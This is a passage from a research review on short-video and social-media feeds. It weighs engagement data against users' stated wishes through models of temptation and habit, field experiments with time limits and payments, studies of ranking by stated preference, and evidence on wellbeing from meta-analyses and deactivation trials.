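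Sudden quitting depends more heavily on the assumption that users foresee their own impulses. If Mara believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, she expects a visit to be worth 1 and keeps visiting, but her sessions average 19 clips and leave her 4 worse off. She would quit only after learning that p is 0.9.

People seem to forecast their use fairly well. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to predict how much they would use six kinds of app, including Instagram and YouTube, over the next three weeks. The control group underestimated their use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. They guessed too low in every survey, even after just being reminded of their recent use. This is close to the foresight the model requires, since system 2 only has to be right on average. But the study tested forecasts of minutes, and people can predict those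 correctly while misjudging what the time will be worth to them. The study also took place in 2020 and did not cover TikTok.

Evidence on regret supports the idea of a wanted phase followed by an unwanted one. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a field study of social media sessions, the gap between how long people meant to stay and how long they actually stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). Once the researchers accounted for the gap, the coefficient on length fell to 0.18. This is roughly what the model implies, since a long session that the user wanted does the user no harm. Participants described knowing that they were overrunning and being unable to stop, which matches the second phase. They also described noticing only afterwards how much time had passed, which is harder to reconcile with a system 2 that always detects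 when the user has had enough.

The most serious omission is habit. In the model, an evening of scrolling has no effect on the next. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add 22 minutes a day to people's use if one ignores habit formation, and 48 minutes if one includes it, because giving in today makes the apps more appealing tomorrow. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) examined the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users and found that their daily viewing doubled after 80 days. A user with fixed p and q would not increase their viewing like this. The growth might come from habit or from a recommender that got better at finding videos they liked, and viewing time alone doesn't show which. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) partly fills this gap by simulating users who have both a habitual and a planning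 system, with a recommender that adapts to them.

### Quitting and coming back

Heavy users sometimes quit all at once. A 22-year-old woman in *Can Watching Online Videos Be Addictive?*, an interview study of young adults in China, used to watch short videos all day until her phone ran out of power. She later uninstalled the app. In *Exploring How Youth Use TikTok for Mental Health Information in British Columbia*, some young people who worried about how much time they spent on TikTok also deleted it, while others looked for ways to cut down. We can't tell from these anecdotes how common such exits are.

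Users who quit don't always stay away. *Research on the mechanism of short video information interaction behavior* quotes a college student who felt bored and anxious after uninstalling an app and would download it "again and again". The students in that study had psychological disorders, so they may not be typical. The model can still account for their behavior if quitting makes the rest of life temporarily worse, which lowers W. With p and q both at 0.9 and v at 1.5, a visit is worth −4 when W is 1, and Mara stays away. If boredom lowers W to 0.7, a visit is worth 1.7, and she reinstalls the app. Her return would look like renewed enthusiasm for the content, even though the content hasn't changed.

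Mood might work in a similar way. A survey of 420 people, *Understanding users negative emotions and continuous usage intention in short video platforms* (2024), found that remorse after watching went with a weaker intention to keep using the apps and sadness with a stronger one. Both are bad experiences, so a platform that took continued use as a sign of satisfaction would misread the sad users. (The survey measured what people intended, not what they went on to do.)

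*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models users who can leave a platform temporarily. Satisfaction accumulates over past visits, and the more of it users have, the likelier they are to stay. Users who leave may return, but "friction", such as a rival app that is hard to put down, makes this less likely. The platform maximises revenue, trading some of it for satisfaction when that keeps users around. Greater friction lowers its revenue but can increase total engagement, because the platform earns more by choosing more satisfying content when lost users are hard to win back. More engagement can therefore go with happier users in this model, since only satisfaction brings people back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users also need a reason to return, but impulse can keep them on the platform once they are there.

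### Training the feed by refusing

So far Mara could only stay or leave. Since the feed learns from her, she could also refuse tempting clips to get better ones later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. In his model, system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to spend on it. The platform maximises engagement and infers the user's type from these decisions.

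Suppose tempting items give Mara a reward of 3, while better items give her 4 but hold her for half as long. The platform serves the tempting items by default because enough other users prefer them. Each time Mara refuses one, she gives up 3 now and gains only 1 on each later item, so she will refuse only if her planning horizon is longer than 4/(4 − 3) = 4 interactions. If the tempting items were worth 3.9, the horizon would have to exceed 40. A user with a shorter horizon accepts whatever the platform prefers to serve, and the platform would conclude from her behaviour that she likes it.

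A slightly annoying button makes this easier. If Mara can signal her lack of interest with a click that lowers her utility by 0.1, the horizon she needs falls from 4 to 2.6. An impulsive user has no reason to press the button, because pressing it is annoying and brings no pleasure, so the click identifies Mara as someone who wants the better items. She no longer has to turn down every tempting item to show this.

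Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the platform has worked out users' strategies, which overestimates both users and the platform. The division of labour between the systems also fits a music service, where someone picks a first song and lets the rest play, better than a feed, where each clip starts before the user has decided anything.

### When the signal is merely crude

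Engagement can also mislead a platform whose users have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user two items. The user takes the better one, or neither if something outside the platform is better than both. Choices therefore reveal preferences, but the platform counts each choice as one unit of engagement whether the user barely liked the item or loved it.

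There are two types of item. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone, say 1 on average. Niche items are worth −1 to most users and (1 − s)/s to fans, who make up a small share s of users. If one user in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to each fan. Averaged over all users, niche items are worth zero, the same as the outside option. Every item's value also varies at random from one occasion to the next.

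When a platform offers two popular items, the chance that a user picks one of them is 84.5%. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this chance to 75.5% for a user who isn't a fan of the niche item and raises it to almost 100% for a fan. The fan's engagement rises by only about 15 percentage points, even though their utility rises from about 1.9 to about 99. If fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing everyone popular items forever, and it never learns who the fans are.

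Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative called PEAR, which works as follows:

1. Start by offering each user one popular and one niche item.
2. After each choice, update the estimated probability that this user is a fan, using Bayes' rule.
3. Keep offering the mixed pair while that probability is at least as high as it was at the start.
4. If it falls below the starting level, offer only popular items from then on.

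The platform only needs to know roughly how fans' choices differ from other users' choices and to be willing to find out which kind of user it has, and it never measures utility.

The test loses little engagement because it is short. Someone who isn't a fan picks the niche item only 9% of the time, so one round is enough for most people. When fans are very rare, a non-fan sees a mixed pair about 1.1 times on average, and each time lowers engagement by 9 percentage points, for a total loss of about a tenth of one choice. The importance of that loss depends on how much the platform values the future. If each round counts for 1% less than the one before, a user's lifetime engagement equals about 84 choices, and PEAR reduces it by 0.12% while raising average utility by 53.4%. A platform that cared only about the current round would lose 10.6% of its engagement and gain 29.3% in utility, which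 may be why an impatient company would not try PEAR.

The whole 53.4% gain goes to the fans, while nearly all users lose a little. The gain stays large however rare the fans are, because the model makes niche items more valuable to each fan as the number of fans shrinks. Real catalogues may not work this way. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, found that targeted recommendations helped moderately popular titles most. The biggest titles needed less help, and the smallest may have been too niche to target effectively. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme tastes, using a simpler policy that offers mixed pairs for a set number of rounds and then sticks to the type the user chose more often. When strong niche tastes were rare and the platform was patient, this policy also raised utility substantially while reducing engagement very little.

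PEAR depends on showing two items at once, so that a user who dislikes the niche one still has something to choose, but a short-video feed plays one clip at a time. For a single slot, the same formulas give a non-fan a 27% chance of accepting a niche clip and a 73% chance of accepting a popular one, and the test reduces lifetime engagement by about 0.9%. That reduction is seven times as large as with two slots but still small, and the user can end a failed test within seconds by swiping.

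The policy does not account for temptation, however, because it treats every choice as sincere. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work. If the niche item were a street fight and Mara kept choosing it against her better judgement, PEAR would classify her as a fan and keep offering her more.

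## Experiments comparing use with users' own stated wishes

People can say they want to scroll less without meaning it, which gives sceptics a reason to trust the viewing log instead. Two teams of economists therefore gave people ways to act on their wishes. Both teams asked participants to make choices that could cost them real money, and one also let them lock their own apps. These experiments concern how much people use an app. Other researchers asked about single posts and articles, which is closer to what a recommender system has to decide, but their participants had nothing at stake when they answered.

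### Bonuses and self-set limits

Allcott and colleagues collected forecasts of phone use and also tested two treatments on 1,933 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. An app on each participant's phone recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these in total.

A random quarter of the participants received a bonus for cutting back during one three-week period. It paid $50 for every hour they took off their daily average, up to $150, or $2.50 per hour of use avoided. Separately, a random 60% of participants could set daily time limits on their apps, with changes taking effect the next day. When they reached a limit, some could get more time immediately, some after a wait of up to twenty minutes, and some not at all.

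The bonus tests whether the apps are habit-forming, because if they are, people should still use them less after the payments stop. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, during the bonus period. It was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. Habit alone does not indicate a problem, since people also grow fonder of an instrument as they learn to play it.

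Letting people set limits on their phone use tests for self-control problems, because someone who always uses her phone as much as she planned gains nothing from a limit. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet in the final three weeks, after the surveys were over, 78% of the group given the option still had limits tight enough to have restricted their earlier use. Over twelve weeks, having the option cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

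Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results to reach their long-run estimate of 48 minutes a day:

1. A price of $2.50 an hour removed 56 minutes of use a day. If demand follows a straight line, it would take a price of about $2.68 an hour to remove a full hour.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits removed 24.3 minutes a day. A price of 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour would have done the same. This is the model's measure of temptation, and it assumes that the limits removed all of it.
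3. The bonus effect faded at a rate that reveals the strength of habit. An extra minute a day in one three-week period directly adds about 0.34 minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and 0.49 in total.
4. In the long run, each minute that temptation adds therefore brings 0.49 minutes of habitual use, which brings 0.49 times as much again, and so on. The sum is 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives the 48 minutes, or 31% of 153.

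The experiment measured only the first half of those 48 minutes. The second half is a prediction of what would happen once old habits faded, and it fits the data rather poorly. If weaker habits make the apps less appealing, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep up their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits and to prices. In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues put the share at about one-third, but that figure comes from the same experiment.

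Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. Participants set limits that would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but they often gave themselves extra time. The model counts only the reduction they achieved and treats the rest of the planned cut as use they wanted. On the other hand, participants spent about 12 of the freed minutes on other apps on the same phone, so total screen time fell by less than the headline figure.

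Participants' forecasts also look less accurate when compared with the effect of temptation. They underestimated their use by six minutes a day, a quarter of the 24 minutes that temptation added. Someone who plans her evenings by such forecasts knows that she will overrun but underestimates by how much.

Participants varied widely around these averages. According to the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start of the study, 42% said they were using their phones the right amount. A platform that assumed all its users wanted to use it less would be wrong about many of them.

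The loss looks surprisingly small in money terms. The average participant with access to the limits was willing to give up $4.20 to keep them for three weeks. The model gives a similar figure for the harm from overuse, which is half of 0.405 hours × $1.09, or about $0.22 a day and $4.62 over three weeks. The product is halved because the model uses a straight-line demand curve, so the first unwanted minutes are nearly worth having. Temptation can take up a lot of time even though each minute makes little difference to the user's welfare. The researchers still put the total loss at roughly $19.2 billion a year for 240 million American users, excluding any lasting benefit or harm from past use.

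These prices are somewhat weaker evidence than the limits. The researchers carried out the priced choices for only about 0.2% of participants, whom a computer had picked in advance, whereas the limits worked on the phone of everyone who set them. Setting a limit is also a choice, so it should carry some weight even with an economist who trusts only choices. But a limit applies to a whole app, so it can show that Mara wants to spend less time on her feed without showing which clips she would give up.

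### What users would pay for everyone to leave

Even if Mara had perfect self-control, she might wish TikTok did not exist and still open it every evening, because all her friends are on it and she doesn't want to be left out.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 students at American colleges. They asked the students to put a price on three ways of leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The averages below are for active users.

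| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student leaves | Wants $59 | Wants $47 |
| This student leaves, given that the other participating students are leaving too | Wants $40 | Wants $36 |
| All participating students leave, including this one | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |

The first row shows the usual measure of what an app is worth to its users, and it suggests that the apps are worth a lot. By that measure, 93% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users benefit from the app. By the third measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would be better off if the app did not exist.

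Both measures can be right because they compare the app with different alternatives. If a campus without TikTok is valued at zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$28 on average. Being the only one to leave is worth $59 less, or −$87, because the student's friends keep using it without her. She is therefore right to stay, even though she would be better off if nobody used it. This explanation does not depend on impulse or a mistaken forecast.

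Students who had no account would pay an average of $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram. When the researchers asked active users why they stayed on an app they would rather see gone, the most common reason they gave was fear of missing out.

Agreeing to leave together would not solve the problem by itself. The second row shows that even with other participating students gone, the average TikTok user would still want $40 to stay away, so each student would have a reason to go back. Part of that $40 may reflect TikTok content unrelated to campus, such as videos by strangers, which would remain.

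The students' offers to pay for a world without TikTok seem to have been sincere, although they could have doubted that anyone would deliver it. According to the trial's registration (Bursztyn 2025, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*), the researchers selected some students by lottery to actually deactivate their own accounts. The campus-wide deactivation was to go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of this at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence. If the offers had been insincere, the students who expected to have to pay should have offered less.

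The researchers also considered whether students simply dislike technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones. They asked another group the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. Those students valued the apps highly and wanted them to exist, even when asked about everyone's use. The wording of the questions therefore doesn't produce the negative result by itself.

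The evidence covers only students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do, and only four-week breaks. Bursztyn and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the 2025 *American Economic Review* version.

This problem with inferring preferences from a log is different from temptation. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, W, the value of doing something else, doesn't depend on other users. Here, each friend who stays on the app lowers W. We can correctly infer from the log that Mara prefers the app to her alternative, but not that the app has made the alternative worse. Better ranking might make her time on the app more valuable, but she could still prefer that everyone left.

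The social problem and the self-control problem can also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's use draws in others, self-control problems will increase use by more than their experiment could measure, because it changed the phones of scattered individuals but not their friends' phones.

### Asking about each tweet

Unlike the two experiments above, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared one post with another. The study involved 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said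 for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average, so this difference is very small. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with engagement ranking. A company that judged by time spent would therefore see a clear improvement, even though users found the ranking barely better overall and worse for political tweets.

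The political tweets that engagement ranking selected expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, its selections were also more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24 each. Participants felt angrier (0.27) and slightly happier (0.12) after reading them. The ranking strengthened every emotion the researchers asked about, although they had expected it to make people feel better because they assumed Twitter would want users to come back.

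They then built a third feed from the same tweets, using only participants' answers. Each tweet scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and the feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. If someone said yes to four of twenty tweets, no to seven, and was indifferent to nine, her new feed would contain the four she wanted and six of the nine she was indifferent to, picked at random.

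This feed was happier than the engagement feed, and less angry, sad and anxious. It was also less partisan and hostile, but nearly all of that reduction came from showing readers fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on their own side, which they disliked. Attacks on the other side, which readers didn't mind, were about as common as in the engagement feed.

When the researchers made a small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and did not increase the user's exposure to her own side. Breaking ties this way never puts a tweet that the user rejected above one that she wanted. But it does mean that the platform pursues its own aim wherever the user is indifferent, and ties are common when users answer on a three-point scale.

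Earlier research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Engagement ranking favoured people from the user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced that bias. Favouring one's own group may be partly an impulse in the case of race and a considered view in the case of politics. Asking users what they want can correct a bias that comes from impulse, but it will reproduce one that reflects their considered views.

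The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if there were any to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. The chronological list partly reflects the algorithm as well as deliberate choice, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Milli and colleagues published the study in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

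### Arguing as a sign of interest

In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's general values with their X feeds. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, who completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as humility, tolerance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected both their algorithmic feed and the posts of accounts they followed. The posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them.

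Replies seem to explain much of the difference. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Gault (2026) reports that people often replied to posts that clashed with their values. He adds that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X appeared to learn more from them than from more common reactions. Stanford University's summary of the study, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This claim is too broad, because the clash Epstein describes to Gault is in replies, and most engagement consisted of likes and reposts.

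A reply can be a thank-you or a furious correction, and a model that predicts replies treats both as a reason to show similar posts. In X's published weights, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like. But replies are also rarer, and the feeds in the audit are nearly two years older than the weights, so the weights don't show whether this explanation is right. The audit doesn't show this either, because it observed the feed without changing it. An experiment that lowered the weight on replies for a random group of users would be a better test.

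The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious when speaking to Gault, and said X might simply carry more right-wing content.

X may have changed since. According to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that X had adjusted its algorithm and that recommendations of such provocative posts had fallen by an order of magnitude. Even with that drop, the remaining posts might not match users' values any better.

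Several of the same researchers have tried ranking by values directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people choose a weight for each of the 19 values and reordered their feeds to match. The correlation between the new order and the engagement order was only 0.06, which means the two orders matched on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

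That result shows that engagement ranking largely leaves out the values people choose, but not that it works against them. A value ranking also leaves out things people want from a feed, such as news about friends or a good joke. Participants recognised the result of their own settings only 72.6% of the time when they had set one value and 61.5% when they had set several. Epstein warns that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes, much as the third feed in the Twitter study kept attacks on the other side.

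### What people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders with different targets. They first showed 898 people posts about 52 news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They used these answers to train models that predicted both ratings for ten of the articles from people's reactions to the other 42.

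In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts. Each was then randomly assigned to receive the article that the models predicted they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or one picked at random. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so that the ratings would not come only from people who were keen to read it. The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" recommenders picked different articles. In such cases, the "ideal" recommender was more likely to offer personal finance tips, and the "actual" one a paternity scandal.

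| Outcome | "Actual" recommender | "Ideal" recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Both recommenders did better than random choice on every measure, including how much better off readers felt. Engagement with the other posts therefore carried some information about what people would ideally read, as well as what they would engage with. Platforms already log this kind of reaction, but the models could learn to predict ideals from it only because the researchers had first asked 898 people for ideal ratings to train on.

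In the second row, the more clickable article was also the more enjoyable one, which complicates the usual story that engagement tempts people away from what they enjoy. Users' considered preferences favored the other article, the same pattern as with Mara's celebrity gossip. Users of a platform that switched to ideal preferences would give up some pleasure for something they rate more highly on reflection. Whether that makes them better off, as the paper's title puts it, depends on whether one judges by the second row of the table or the third.

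The cheap-talk objection is stronger here than against the phone limits. Participants said they would pay about 19% more per month for the "ideal" service, but nobody asked them to pay. People may also be tempted to give a flattering answer when asked what they would ideally read. The enjoyment ratings are some evidence against this, because people who only wanted to look serious would presumably have claimed to enjoy the finance tips as well.

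Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to look good by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design a news feed for an imaginary person. All 20 had said they wanted high-quality news and then engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. The feeds they designed had better sources than one that maximised engagement, and the participants considered their own designs more satisfying. But people may pick worthier news for someone else than they would want themselves. The study also cannot show how common the gap between stated wishes and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded the four respondents who didn't have one.

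Each participant in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment read only one article, so it could not show whether the satisfaction lasts or whether people would leave if they were repeatedly shown finance tips. The "ideal" group said they were slightly more willing to use the service again, but the experiment did not test whether they would. A platform could run both recommenders for a few months to see which group came back.

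## Short-video watching and wellbeing

Time limits and payments can show what people want from an app, but not whether the app makes their lives better or worse. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people how much short video they watch and how they feel. On average, heavier users feel somewhat worse. Watching may make them feel worse, but people who already feel bad may also watch more, or something else, such as living alone, may cause both.

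### Hours watched and "addictive" use

*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies with 98,299 participants. It reported each link as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. People who used short video more tended to have poorer attention (r = −.38) and weaker impulse control (−.41). They also tended to have worse mental health, but this link was weaker overall (−.21) and strongest for stress (−.34) and anxiety (−.33). The review found no link with body image or self-esteem.

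Those mental health measures mostly record problems in people's lives. *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies with 96,676 participants, also covered subjective wellbeing and positive emotions. It found no significant correlation between short-video use and either one.

In both reviews, the results depended heavily on how a study measured use. Some studies counted hours or visits, while many used questionnaires designed to detect addiction. The table compares these two kinds of measure, using a breakdown of Nguyen and colleagues' results that the news site Silicon Canals reported. Positive numbers mean that heavier use went with a worse outcome.

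| Outcome | Amount of use | Addiction-style scales |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer cognition (Nguyen and colleagues) | .20 | .37 |
| Poorer mental health (Nguyen and colleagues) | .10 | .32 |
| Depression (Tang and colleagues) | .09 | .34 |
| Anxiety (Tang and colleagues) | −.02 | .38 |

A correlation of .10 is small. If both quantities follow a bell curve, someone who watches more than average has a 53% chance of having worse mental health than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At .32 the chance is 60%. The link between amount of use and depression stops being statistically significant if any one of four studies is left out. In their discussion, Tang and colleagues call the −.02 correlation for anxiety significant and suggest that routine watching may relieve anxiety. But its confidence interval runs from −.18 to .14, so the link could be weak in either direction.

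The figures in the right-hand column are higher partly because the scales measure loss of control, preoccupation and use that interferes with daily life. *Research Insights on ‘Problematic Use of Short Video’* describes the problem as uncontrolled viewing that harms people's health, daily lives and work. People whose lives are going badly will score higher on a scale built on that description, so it is no surprise that high scorers have worse mental health.

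A single overlapping item can noticeably raise a scale's correlation with distress. Suppose a scale adds up ten answers that vary independently, and one of them measures distress. The total will correlate with distress at 1/√10, or about .32, even if the other nine answers are unrelated to it. On real scales the answers tend to correlate with each other, which reduces this effect. If the other nine correlate with each other at .4, the figure falls to about .16, which is still larger than the correlation between hours watched and mental health.

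The scales may still measure something that hours of watching do not. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two users can have sessions of the same length even though one wanted every clip and the other wanted to leave halfway through. A question about failing to stop could distinguish these users. Testing whether unwanted watching is associated with lower wellbeing would require a scale that includes questions about failing to stop but none about health or mood.

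Neither review can establish cause and effect. Nguyen and colleagues report that 87% of the studies they reviewed were correlational and only about 10% accounted for other social media use. Most participants also reported both their own viewing and their own mood, so a bad day could affect both sets of answers. Most of the evidence also comes from Asia. About three-quarters of the studies Nguyen and colleagues reviewed took place there, and 55 of the 58 that Tang and colleagues reviewed took place in China.

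### Experiments on short-video apps

Some of these links weaken or reverse when researchers test them more directly. Nguyen and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that people who watched more short video had poorer sustained attention. But when they ran a long-term experiment, Lin and colleagues found no significant change in attention after people watched short videos.

*Digital gratification*, a 2025 natural experiment from rural China, used a national survey that follows the same people over several years to compare changes in depression scores between frequent short-video watchers and other people. Frequent watching went with better mental health at first, but the benefit faded in later periods. The benefit was larger in areas with weaker economies, which makes sense if a feed is worth more to people who have less else to do. It was also larger where the pandemic was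 less severe. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is hard to guarantee when people choose whether to watch.

Random assignment avoids this problem, but few studies of short-video apps have used it. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an early field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers paid one group to stop using the app for four weeks and another to turn off its personalised recommendations. People in the first group reported worse mental health than the control group and went back to using the app about as much as before. Those who turned off personalisation used Douyin less after the experiment, felt more negative about it and reported working or studying more efficiently.

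Quitting made people feel worse, perhaps because they lost something they valued, were going through an unpleasant adjustment that would have passed, or felt left out while their friends were still on the app. A platform can't conclude from this result that its product is good for people, because we would expect the same result from a product that people find painful to give up. Distinguishing these explanations would take a longer experiment, or one in which groups of friends quit together.

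Gao (2025) registered a trial with a similar design, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, due to run from December 2024 to February 2025. One group would log out of their accounts, which stops the algorithm from working, and another would avoid Douyin completely. Gao planned to measure subjective wellbeing and cognitive skills through surveys and to check use against the screen-time records on participants' phones.

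Shorter breaks from several apps at once have produced more encouraging results. ICT Health's *One-week social media pause linked to better mental well-being* (2025) describes a study of 295 Americans aged 18 to 24, whose symptoms of anxiety, depression and insomnia improved after a week of limiting their use of social media, including TikTok. But the break was optional, as *Social media detox and youth mental health* explains, so the people who took it may have been those who expected it to help. Some would probably have felt better a week later anyway, especially if they joined when feeling unusually bad.

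Breaks can also have drawbacks. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports on a UK government trial that restricted teenagers' access to apps. Teenagers who relied on Snapchat to talk to their friends felt the most disconnected.

### A benchmark from Facebook and Instagram

The best estimate of how much quitting an app affects people's mood comes from a much larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, who also worked on the experiment with phone limits, led it with a team that included researchers at Meta.

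The experiment took place before the 2020 American election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off for the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about deactivation, and the time they were asked to stay off differed by five weeks between the groups. At the end, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

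Quitting Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook improvement would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of the index to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three emotions, the improvement is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Therapies and other psychological interventions improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so quitting Facebook did about 22% as much and quitting Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the large number of outcomes tested.

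These figures are good evidence that neither platform was making its average user miserable, but they are weaker evidence about short video. Instagram had launched Reels in the United States only that August. People who quit Instagram also spent all of their freed time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, and people who quit Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs that way. The experiment therefore mostly compared using one app with using others. If the other apps were just as bad for people, quitting all of them could have a larger effect.

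The effect may also be larger for some people than the small average suggests. Women aged 18 to 24 who quit Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for men and for older women were less than half as large, and the true effects could be zero. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over benefited more than younger people. These comparisons were unplanned, so they could partly reflect chance. The benefit did not differ significantly between heavy and light users, although heavy users gave up more.

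The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if everyone quit. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier research by Luca Braghieri and others, which found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, even though the site did not yet have a news feed. Whole campuses gained access at once, so this estimate includes the effects of other students' use, which an experiment on scattered individuals leaves out. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study seem to have expected such a difference, since they wanted to be paid to quit alone but would pay for everyone to quit.

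The study also gives a reason to distrust the correlations in the two reviews. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, comparing heavier with lighter users and following the same people over time. The estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. A correlation between watching and mood can therefore understate a harm as well as exaggerate it.

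### Switching videos to escape boredom

Constant switching between videos is one way a feed could make people feel worse. Tam and Inzlicht's *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024) reports seven experiments with 1,223 participants in total. It defines boredom as wanting to be engaged in something satisfying but not managing to be. On its account, people get bored when an activity holds their attention less than they would like, and they switch to close that gap. But switching also interrupts what they were watching and reminds them of what else they could watch.

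The first experiment tested whether boredom leads to switching. The researchers gave 140 American adults ten minutes with a set of boring videos and ten minutes with a set of interesting ones. People skipped to the next video a median of eight times in the boring set and four times in the interesting set.

Next, they asked 231 students to imagine watching with and without the option to switch. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students expected their boredom to be 3.56 if they could switch and 4.59 if they couldn't. About 81% said they would rather be able to switch.

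Another 159 students then tried both conditions. In one, they watched a single ten-minute video that they could not skip. In the other, they had ten minutes with seven videos of about five minutes each, and could move to the next whenever they liked. Earlier testing had found the videos about equally interesting. Students were more bored when they could switch (3.72) than when they couldn't (3.26), the opposite of what the first group had predicted. They were also less satisfied (3.90 compared with 4.34) and found the experience less meaningful. An experiment that let people skip forwards and backwards within one long video produced a similar result.

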